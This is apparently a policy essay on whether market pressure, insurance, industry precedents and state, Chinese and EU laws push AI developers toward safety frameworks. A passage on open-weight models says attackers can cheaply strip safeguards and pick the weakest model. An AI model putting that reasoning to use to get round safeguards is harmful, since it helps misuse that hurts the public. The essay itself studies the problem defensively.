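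The founders' control also protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut safety spending. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which should make the share price matter somewhat less to them. Investors therefore have less influence whether they want more safety or less, and much depends on the judgment of the seven cofounders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough of them have left, though he thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body.

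### Whether Anthropic could afford a pause

To test a company's promise to delay a launch, Sharma suggests that the board ask its finance chief what would happen if a launch slipped by 90 days, including which computing bills would continue and which customers could complain. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the promise is worth very little.

Anthropic could probably survive a 90-day launch delay. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent on revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which implies costs of about $15 billion. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand, so a quarter with no revenue would use up only about a ninth of that, and it could still sell its existing models during the delay.

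In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It seems to have kept enough cash for a short pause while signing contracts that would make a pause of several years extremely damaging. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and Mills reports that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements and lose access to the computers.

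### What the share price shows

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0. It expected the score to land between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing had answered questions about founder control and the trust, which left much more room to fall than to rise. Investors then bid the shares up 17 percent on the first day. That rise does not rule out a discount, because nobody can observe what an ordinary corporation with the same business would have fetched.

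Anthropic's valuation is also a poor guide to what investors thought of its pause commitment. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company had the commitment when it was valued at $4 billion and still had it at $183 billion in September 2025. Anthropic dropped the commitment when it was valued at $380 billion, and it was valued at $965 billion when it filed its first paperwork for the listing. The article points out this pattern but doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the commitment.

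Critics could take this as a sign that investors wanted the commitment gone, but Anthropic's value had already grown about 46-fold while the commitment was in force, so it hardly deterred them. Investors may not have expected the company to keep the commitment, or they may have thought a pause too unlikely to affect the price.

Investors' reactions to future safety incidents will be easier to study now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. A researcher can compare the share price just before and after an incident and subtract the movement in similar companies' shares. The method works best for sudden news about a company whose price is otherwise steady, which Anthropic's isn't. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week of the listing, and that by 4 December they stood about 45 percent above it. Amid such swings, even a loss of several billion dollars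 over a safety failure would be hard to detect.

### How insurance could reward safety

Insurers have a financial interest in preventing losses, and they know how to charge careless customers more. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in insured damage. The insurer would pay out an average of $10 million a year, so it has to charge at least that. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.5 percent, the average falls to $2.5 million. A developer that can prove the improvement could save up to $7.5 million a year in premiums, enough to cover a $5 million safeguard.

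An insurer needs evidence before offering a discount, so it may send auditors or require the developer to meet a standard. It can also exclude some kinds of damage from the policy, leaving the developer to pay for them. If insurers all asked for the same protections, even a company that ignored its rivals' practices would have a reason to adopt them.

So far, insurers have worked hard to avoid AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to ordinary business liability policies. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.

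A blanket insurance exclusion does little to reward safety because it treats careful and careless developers alike. But a business that knows it will have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes might choose the chatbot more carefully, which would favor developers with reliable products.

A few insurers instead sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began using the Lloyd's insurance market to offer policies that pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. For example, a customer might have a claim if the share of questions its chatbot answers correctly falls from 95 to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose founders include former staff of Anthropic and METR, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. A company that passes an audit against the standard can use the result to get insurance.

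Insurance that a company can get by passing an outside check is the closest thing to the reward that the race-to-the-top theory needs. But the policies mainly cover errors, leaks of private data and agents that take actions they shouldn't. Businesses using AI buy them because these losses are common enough to worry about. The policies give developers a reason to build dependable agents, but little reason to prevent an engineered pandemic.

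### Losses too large to insure

According to Nolan, Anthropic admitted in its S-1 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. This weakens insurers' incentive to reward safety well before a catastrophe happens, because an insurer whose payout is capped has no financial reason to care how far the damage might exceed the cap.

The following invented figures are for a policy that pays at most $500 million. They leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

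| What a safeguard prevents | Size of the loss | Yearly chance it removes | Worth to society | Premium it saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes customers' files | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $1 million | $1 million |
| A large theft of private data | $500 million | 1 in 500 | $1 million | $1 million |
| A catastrophe | $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $50,000 |

The third safeguard is worth 100 times as much to society as either of the others, but it saves the developer only a twentieth as much in premiums. A developer guided by its insurer's prices would therefore put far more effort into preventing deleted files than into preventing the catastrophe.

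Insurers also rely on losses happening separately, so that premiums from a thousand houses can pay for the few that burn down. But a single fault in an AI model could harm a thousand companies that use it on the same day. Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, so to price the risk, an insurer would need the same tests and guesses that developers already argue about.

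### What compulsory cover might change

A legislature could require every frontier developer to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. This would affect even holdouts that ignore critics, recruits and customers. Insurers could then stop a developer from operating legally if they all refused to cover it. But a simple requirement to buy $500 million of cover would leave the figures in the table unchanged, and a requirement to buy $1 trillion might shut down even careful developers, since no insurer could sell that much.

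The Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear power, is one compromise. It requires the owner of a nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, about $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage.

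A similar pool for AI would give developers a new reason to care about one another's safety. If nine developers each had to pay up to $10 billion for a disaster that any one of them caused, Anthropic would have a financial interest in whether xAI's filters worked, and therefore a reason to share its own. The pool would still hold only $90 billion, so most of the damage from a true catastrophe would fall on the public. A limit on liability would also weaken a very valuable company's incentive to prevent disasters.

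Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating the Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes an accident that could have been a disaster too large to insure, courts should make its developer pay for that risk as well as for the actual harm. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and the same failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The developer would owe the hospital $10 million, plus $1 billion for the risk of the larger loss. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that one without much money couldn't escape the charge by going bankrupt.

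The proposal would give a company a financial reason to guard against a catastrophe before it happens. However, a court would have to estimate that 1-in-1,000 chance, and the two sides would hire experts whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. The proposal also works only for dangers that give some warning through smaller accidents. For example, a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon might lead to no lawsuits until someone used the weapon.

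## How voluntary security and transparency practices spread across the technology industry

Customers, investors and insurers give AI developers little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Software companies have long had a milder version of this problem, because security measures often protect people who don't pay for them. Even so, some voluntary practices spread from a few companies to nearly all of them, while others collected hundreds of signatures but changed very little.

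### Encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so someone on the same network can't read or alter what passes between them. Netscape introduced it in 1994, mainly for payments, and most other pages didn't use it for years. Google made it the default for Gmail in 2010. To use HTTPS, a website needed a certificate, a file used to verify the site's identity, which its owner usually had to buy and install by hand.

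A nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group, removed most of that cost. Its service, Let's Encrypt, used automated software to issue its first publicly trusted certificate, free of charge, in September 2015. According to ISRG (2025), Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018. The website builders Squarespace and Shopify contributed substantially to that growth by building the service into their products, so many site owners got encryption without having to make a decision.

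In Google's Chrome browser, HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent of page loads in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, as Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default*. The worldwide share in Firefox was lower, rising from below 30 percent to around 80 percent. Both shares then stopped rising.

Browsers also began to penalize sites that didn't encrypt their pages. In January 2017, Chrome started labeling unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. But the Chromium Blog (2016) had reported in November 2016 that more than half of the pages desktop users loaded were encrypted, so the labels can't explain the first part of the rise, although Google had announced them that September. Free certificates probably explain some of that early rise, but a few very large sites account for many page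 loads, and those sites could always afford certificates. In *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025), Josh Aas, who runs the nonprofit, says it played a leading role but can't take all the credit.

9to5Google (2023) reported that by August 2023, 5 to 10 percent of Chrome's traffic was still unencrypted and Google considered its label for unencrypted pages "insufficient". Many people didn't notice the label, and others noticed it too late. Some sites load an unencrypted page that immediately redirects visitors to an encrypted one, so they never see the label. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits and found that many of them hadn't switched because the issue hadn't received attention, not because switching was especially hard.

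In October 2025, Google announced a stronger penalty for public sites without HTTPS. From October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to any such site. In a trial, the median user saw less than one of these warnings a week.

Google could hardly have introduced these warnings in 2015. If 40 percent of pages are encrypted and a browser warns before every unencrypted one, someone who opens 100 pages a day will see 60 warnings, and will soon ignore them or switch browsers. At 98 percent, the same person will see two. Thompson and colleagues also argue that high adoption makes stronger measures possible. This is good news for the race to the top, because voluntary adoption can make a penalty practical even if not everyone adopts the practice.

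### Deadlines for fixing flaws

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, including competitors' software. The team reports a flaw privately to the company responsible, which has 90 days to fix it before Project Zero publishes the details. A company can get 14 more days if it expects to finish the fix in that time. Such deadlines weren't new. According to the security company Sophos, the US government's response team allowed 45 days and a program called the Zero Day Initiative allowed 120.

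Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw can help attackers, so a company that misses the deadline exposes its own customers. The threat of publication works only if companies believe it. Tim Willis (2020) of Project Zero wrote that the team had made only two exceptions in five years and applied the same rules to Google.

When Project Zero started, some fixes took more than six months. Google (2015) reported that companies had fixed 85 percent of 154 flaws within 90 days. For flaws reported since October 2014, the figure was 95 percent, but that overstates the companies' speed because it excludes recent flaws they hadn't yet fixed. The later figures in Schoen (2022) are more informative.

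| Year of report | Flaws fixed | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |

Three years before 2021, companies took about 80 days on average to fix a flaw. In 2021, they missed the extended deadline only once. Over the three years, Google fixed 95 percent of the flaws in its own products within 90 days, Apple 87 percent, Microsoft 76 percent, and Oracle only three of seven.

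Schoen suspects that companies learned from one another as they became more open about their practices. But he warns that they may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish. The data therefore show that companies respond to a credible threat of publication, but are weaker evidence that they now fix every flaw promptly. The mix of software the team examined also changed from year to year.

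Willis complained in 2020 that companies too often fixed the reported flaw without dealing with its cause, and that a deadline could make this worse. Project Zero responded by waiting the full 90 days to publish details, even after a quick fix, which gave companies time to look for related flaws and get customers to install the update. Willis (2025) pointed out that even when a chipmaker fixes a flaw on time, phone users stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update and they install it. The team kept the 90-day deadline and began a trial of publicly announcing each report within about a week of making it.

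### Rewards for reporting flaws

Bug bounties, which are payments for reports of software flaws, took 21 years to spread from Netscape to Apple. Netscape offered them for a test version of its browser in 1995. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, started a similar program in 2004, followed by Google in 2010, Facebook in 2011, Microsoft in 2013 and Apple in 2016, although Apple accepted reports only from invited researchers until 2019.

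Apple faced no penalty from browsers or mail services for waiting to offer bug bounties. Companies adopted bounties mainly because they are good value. A company pays only when someone finds a real flaw, and a $10,000 reward costs far less than a $1 million theft. Adoption became easier after 2012, when two new companies, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, began running bounty programs for other companies.

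Companies can also invite reports of security flaws without paying for them. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) found that 20 of the 40 large companies in Germany's DAX stock index had a public way to report a flaw in 2023, and 37 did by January 2025. This increase is poor evidence of voluntary adoption because it was very fast for a practice that security specialists had recommended for decades, and new European cybersecurity rules were on the way. The researchers had also written to all 40 companies about the subject, which may have prompted some to act.

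### Proving who sent an email

Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. Companies have developed several standards to catch this. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, such as paypal.com, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC lets the domain's owner ask mail services to reject messages that fail these checks, put them in the spam folder, or do nothing special.

PayPal, a frequent target of impersonators, acted early by arranging for Yahoo in 2007 and Google in 2008 to block false PayPal messages. At one point the two companies were blocking an average of 200,000 a day, according to Spam Resource's *Where did DMARC come from?* (2012). PayPal, the large mail services and several banks then helped turn the private arrangement into DMARC, which they published in January 2012.

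Companies that weren't constant targets had less reason to adopt these practices. SPF, the oldest of the three, covered about 37 percent of the million most popular domains in 2014, and later studies reviewed in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found between 45 and 54 percent. DMARC adoption was lower. *One month of Google and Yahoo's new requirements for bulk senders* (2024), by Warren, whose employer, Red Sift, sells email security, reports that 91 percent of the world's domains had no DMARC record in January 2024, twelve years after the standard was published.

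By then, the large mail services had started to make senders authenticate their mail. In 2022, Google required some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages fell by 75 percent, Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Google and Yahoo then set stricter rules from February 2024 for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day. Microsoft soon announced it would follow, according to Fleck (2024) in *4 best practices for bulk email senders*.

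Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google saw 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, and 265 billion fewer in 2024. Red Sift counted 2.32 million more domains with DMARC between February and December, more than twice the previous year's rate. That was still only about 3 percent of the domains it tracked. Many domains send little or no mail, so Google's message count is a better measure of how well the rules protected people.

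Google's minimum also influenced what senders adopted. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* accepts a DMARC record even if it is set to take no action against false messages. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) scanned 5.5 million domains that February and found that 30.4 percent had DMARC, but only 12.8 percent had a setting that protects against impersonation. More than half of the adopters had published a record without using its protection. Some were probably testing before they switched to a stricter setting, because a mistake could block their own mail. Even so, senders can evidently meet a gatekeeper's requirement for a record without adding much security.

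### Reports on government data requests

In 2010, Google began publishing the number of government requests it received for its users' data. Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013. Three months later, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about American surveillance. Some described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained data from Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and others. By the end of February 2014, Facebook, Yahoo, Apple, Verizon and AT&T had all published their first reports. Amazon, which newspapers hadn't linked to PRISM, didn't publish one until June 2015.

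Google's example had been available for three years before the leak, which suggests that the scandal mattered more. Companies under suspicion had a lot to gain from publishing, because they could use the numbers to show that governments had asked about only a small fraction of their users. Google's reports also gave them a format to copy. The rush of safety frameworks in February 2025 was similar, except that a deadline prompted it rather than a scandal.

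Transparency reports had limits. The government let companies report national security requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 999. Readers also had to trust the companies' figures, and a company could publish its numbers without refusing any requests.

Rivals would probably copy Anthropic's Risk Reports less readily than companies copied reports on government data requests, because the Risk Reports cover the dangers of Anthropic's own products, while data-request reports mostly describe what governments did.

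### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge organized by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They promised a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including stronger sign-in checks, fewer default passwords and a public policy on reporting flaws.

In its first six months, 248 companies signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge. Jack Cable, who helped run it, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that only about 15 had reported concrete progress. He was pleased with those reports, and every company still had time left in the year it had been given to show progress. He also said CISA probably wouldn't remove companies that did nothing, because the public should be able to see which ones had failed to follow through. The agency hoped a civil-society group would judge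 progress independently.

CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists ten companies and warns that the agency neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it. Amazon's three entries all concern sign-in checks, which are only one of the pledge's seven goals. The list is certainly incomplete. For example, it omits Google, which CISA has praised for work directly related to the pledge. The public record therefore doesn't show how many of the 250 or more signatories kept their promise, which is a weakness in a pledge that relies on public scrutiny.

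Some signatories did make useful changes. Fortinet began requiring automatic security updates for its customers, and Snowflake announced it would end password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Snowflake had a strong reason of its own, because thieves had used stolen passwords in 2024 to take data from many of its customers.

The pledge got a weaker visible response than the Seoul commitments, under which ten of sixteen companies published a safety framework on time. The Seoul group was small and prominent enough for journalists to check each company by name, but few people will notice which of the pledge's 250 software companies failed to write a progress report.

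### A warning from the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of it, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to take part.

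The program was designed much like a safety framework. Each company chose its own targets and methods and assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program but had never done so.

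King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tests whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, worked. They had unusually good data because federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a large pesticide plant with a small paint factory.

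Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than other companies. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were more confident that the program hadn't helped than that it had done harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' progress could easily have credited the program for it.

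King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that let careless companies look like careful ones and escape some of the pressure to improve. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the program began. Members may therefore have received the reputational benefit they wanted even though their emissions didn't improve any faster.

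In a later paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize King and Lenox for not properly accounting for companies' choice of whether to join. Using a different method, they also found that the program didn't reduce pollution, and some of their estimates suggest that the program increased it. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants.

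The results differed for pollution and accidents, as the adoption condition would predict. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Members may have used the program to learn to do things that were already in their interest.

King and Lenox thought "informed outsiders" might need to impose penalties. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no measurable effect on members' emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. Checking that a company has the right procedures may not change much if the procedures don't require results. This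 is a worrying precedent for proposals to have auditors check whether AI developers follow frameworks they wrote themselves.

### What carried a practice to nearly everyone

| Practice | Cost to the adopter | Can outsiders check? | Who can penalize holdouts? | Direct gain | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Very low since 2015 | Yes, instantly | Browsers | Moderate | 95–99% of Chrome page loads |
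| 90-day deadlines | Moderate | Yes, for flaws that outsiders find | Project Zero, by publishing | Moderate | One missed deadline in 2021 |
| Bug bounties | Moderate, and mostly paid per flaw | Partly | Nobody | High | Common at large technology companies |
| DMARC | Low to moderate | Yes | Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft | High for targets of impersonation, low for others | 30.4% of scanned domains, 12.8% with protection |
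| Reports on data requests | Low | Publication yes, figures no | Nobody | High after June 2013 | Usual at large American internet and phone companies |
| Secure by Design | Varies by goal | Partly | Nobody | Varies by goal | Over 250 signatories, ten listed with progress reports |
| Responsible Care | Varies by company | Emissions yes, most practices no | The trade association, which never expelled anyone | High for reputation | No faster cuts in emissions than at other companies |

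Low cost and outside checking weren't enough to make DMARC spread. A basic record costs very little, and anyone could look up which domains lacked one, yet most domains went without one for twelve years. HTTPS spread more widely because it cost little to adopt, visitors could see which sites used it, and browsers eventually warned them about sites that didn't.

Bug bounties and reports on data requests spread without a gatekeeper, which suggests that not every practice needs one. Companies that adopted them benefited directly. Both practices spread mainly among large companies with reputations to protect, and many companies that might have used them did not.

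The two pledges gave members the weakest incentives to follow through. Members got credit as soon as they joined, outsiders found it hard to tell whether they had done the work, and those that did nothing lost very little.

Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially as most are well known because the practices spread. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track users across the web, is a counterexample. All the major browsers offered it, but most advertising companies ignored it. Browsers sent the request but didn't penalize companies that refused it, and advertisers would have lost money by complying.

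### How AI safety frameworks compare

A published safety framework is most like Responsible Care or the Secure by Design pledge. Publishing one takes little effort and earns the developer some credit, but outsiders can't easily check the work behind it. AI has no equivalent of the emissions data that King and Lenox used.

Weaknesses in filters against weapons advice are more like the flaws that Project Zero reports. Testers such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan already publish how well models' defenses hold. They could give every developer the same fixed period to repair a weakness before publishing the result. They would have to leave out the method in the most dangerous cases, and a low score may embarrass a company less than the prospect of hackers attacking its customers. Even so, the practice seems promising to borrow because it doesn't require the agreement of a developer that holds out.

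A pause commitment is unlike any of these practices. Companies had to spend some money or divert some engineers to adopt the most demanding ones, but no company had to hold back its next product while rivals kept selling theirs.

The cost of some safeguards could fall, as it did for HTTPS. A nonprofit might build tests or filters that any developer could use for free, although someone would have to adapt them to each model. Let's Encrypt had an easier task because the same kind of certificate works for almost any website and doesn't need a stronger design as the site grows. AI developers have to strengthen their protections as their models improve, so the cost of a safeguard may rise before other developers adopt it.

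Amazon, Microsoft and Google could act as gatekeepers for AI because they sell other developers' models through their cloud services. They could refuse to offer a model whose developer had no safety framework or system card, and Apple and Google could set similar conditions for chatbots in their app stores. These companies haven't used this power to make frameworks universal. Amazon and Microsoft both started offering DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, although DeepSeek had published no framework.

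A gatekeeper also needs a reason to act. Google has a reason to block fake email, because its users blame Gmail for a bad inbox. A cloud company has less reason to set safety conditions for the models it offers, because it earns money from every popular model and a customer it turns away can go to another cloud company. The three largest cloud companies also build their own models, so a rival developer could reasonably suspect that their safety conditions were meant to keep it out. Google faced similar suspicions over Project Zero, and answered them partly by applying the same disclosure deadline to its own products.

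If the cloud companies agreed on a minimum standard, it could influence some developers that ignore critics and recruits. The standard would matter much less for open-weight models, which customers can download and run without a gatekeeper's approval. The history of DMARC also suggests that the companies should require something more specific than a document.

The comparison with HTTPS is also misleading because a few holdouts matter much more in AI. Each site that uses HTTPS protects its own visitors, so most of the benefit has arrived when 95 percent of page loads are encrypted. Attackers can still exploit unencrypted sites, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but the damage is mostly limited to those sites' visitors. An AI catastrophe would harm people beyond the developer's own users.

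The small number of frontier developers should make agreement easier. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, credits with making American nuclear plants much safer. It had few members, who had little reason to undercut one another because regulation limited competition between them. It was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could inspect plants and in one case ordered a shutdown. There are no more frontier AI developers than there were nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely and have no regulator with comparable power.

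AI developers also have less time. HTTPS took about five years to go from a minority of Chrome's page loads to nearly all of them, even with free certificates, visible results and promotion by the world's most popular browser. In five years, AI developers will replace their leading models many times, and a protection that suited the first model may be too weak for the last.

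## Whether laws and governments can reach the companies that hold out

Browsers and mail services eventually penalized companies that ignored web security standards. Cloud companies and app stores haven't done the same for AI safety, so governments are most likely to put pressure on the five developers at the bottom of the AI Safety Index: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### The holdouts and their reasons

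Four of the five had no published safety framework in mid-2026. xAI had one, so it isn't a holdout if publishing a framework is the only test. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or that crossing one of the framework's thresholds would affect whether xAI released a model. xAI could apparently release a model that crossed a threshold without breaking its own rules.

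xAI may be holding out because it started later than its main rivals and has been trying to catch up ever since. Experimental subjects who fell behind in a simulated race also took more risks. Disbelief in the danger probably isn't the reason, since Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has warned about AI for years and backed SB 1047, the California bill that Anthropic hesitated over.

The Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the most serious risks from AI and sometimes dismiss them. They seem to doubt the danger, so they would see little benefit in a plan to manage it. Mistral also wins customers by offering security work that its rivals' models refuse.

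The three Chinese developers mainly follow their own government's guidance. The Institute's reviewers called this approach to very advanced AI "complete passivity". More charitably, these companies do what their regulator asks, and it hasn't asked for a safety framework. Amodei's theory relies on critics, recruits and customers who care about catastrophic risk, and those in America have little influence over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

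### What China requires

Chinese developers already face one rule stricter than anything in the American state laws. Since August 2023, a company has had to register its model and pass a security assessment before releasing a generative AI service that could sway public opinion, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The company has to show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, mostly about the content a model produces. These rules do much less to establish whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

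The government's concerns have since widened. In February 2025, it listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. Official guidance now covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it isn't binding.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises to one another and the state. Seventeen signed the first set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined when an industry association updated them the following July. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. A company without a framework may therefore still do safety work, but its rivals can't copy tests it keeps private.

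The idea of a safety framework has reached China by another route. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protections and more oversight. One that crosses a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, may face limits on its release or further development. The structure is much like that of Anthropic's RSP. The two organizations offered the framework as an example for developers to follow, but eleven months later Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published their own.

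Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make frameworks compulsory. They point out that China's emergency system already has phases for prevention and early warning, and that thresholds and regular tests would fit into both. This argument seems promising in Beijing because it presents a framework as an extension of Chinese practice. The proposal is also practical because the government already decides which models companies may offer to the public. It could make a framework a condition of registration and reach all three holdouts at once. If companies filed their frameworks privately, though, foreign rivals and researchers would learn very little from them.

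### Why open-weight models limit what adoption can achieve

Mistral and the three Chinese developers have all released open-weight models. This makes their absence more serious than the earlier example of ten developers suggests, because that example gave each developer a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe. That is a fair assumption for accidents, but someone who wants to misuse a model can choose which one.

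Suppose nine models give equally good weapons advice. Getting past the safeguards costs $100,000 at eight of them, but anyone can strip the safeguards from the ninth, an open-weight model, for $500. An attacker can choose the ninth, so the attacker's cost stays at $500 even if the eight careful developers make their filters ten times as hard to beat.

The filters give more protection if the careful developers also have the best models. If the open-weight model is eight months behind, the filters keep each new ability away from most attackers for about eight months. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws, and health agencies could prepare for new biological threats. So the protection depends on the gap between closed and open models as well as on how many developers adopt the filters.

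A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, or add a better filter to copies on other people's computers, so a law has to apply before release to do much good. But open weights let researchers study a model closely and let customers keep their data on their own machines, and a general ban would lose these benefits.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers the release of model weights. It defines "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so a covered developer that publishes weights must also publish a report on the model. Someone who downloads the weights and strips out the safeguards generally isn't covered, because removing them takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and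 left that problem to future laws.

### How company practice became state law

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These clearly include five of the nine elements that METR found in company frameworks: thresholds, protections, security for model weights, oversight and updates. The developer must also explain how it reviews its protections before a release, but the law doesn't require it to hold back a dangerous model. The list leaves out halting development and drawing out a model's full ability, the two rarest elements in the companies' frameworks. California seems to have made only the common practices compulsory.

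The law did adopt one strict idea that also appears in Anthropic's 2023 policy. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it can disregard information only if that information is already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't disregard information just because a rival's model already provides it. The resemblance doesn't prove that legislators got the idea from Anthropic.

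SB 53 became milder as it moved through the legislature. A California Legislature analysis lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept companies' assessments of internal models confidential.

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the revisions brought the act into line with California's law. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million and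 a later one $3 million.

New York had also dropped a requirement for outside audits when it weakened its bill to match California's law. Illinois then went further than either state by requiring outside audits in its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. The states copied each other much as companies are supposed to in a race to the top.

### How the laws compare

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Developers of general-purpose models can use its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, but a company that doesn't sign the Code must show compliance some other way.

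| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits from January 2028, most other duties from January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
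| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two days for the worst damage to infrastructure, five for serious security breaches |
| Outside checks | Describe any use of outsiders | No audit | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

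The Illinois fines and reporting deadlines come from the text of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as it stood before the governor signed it.

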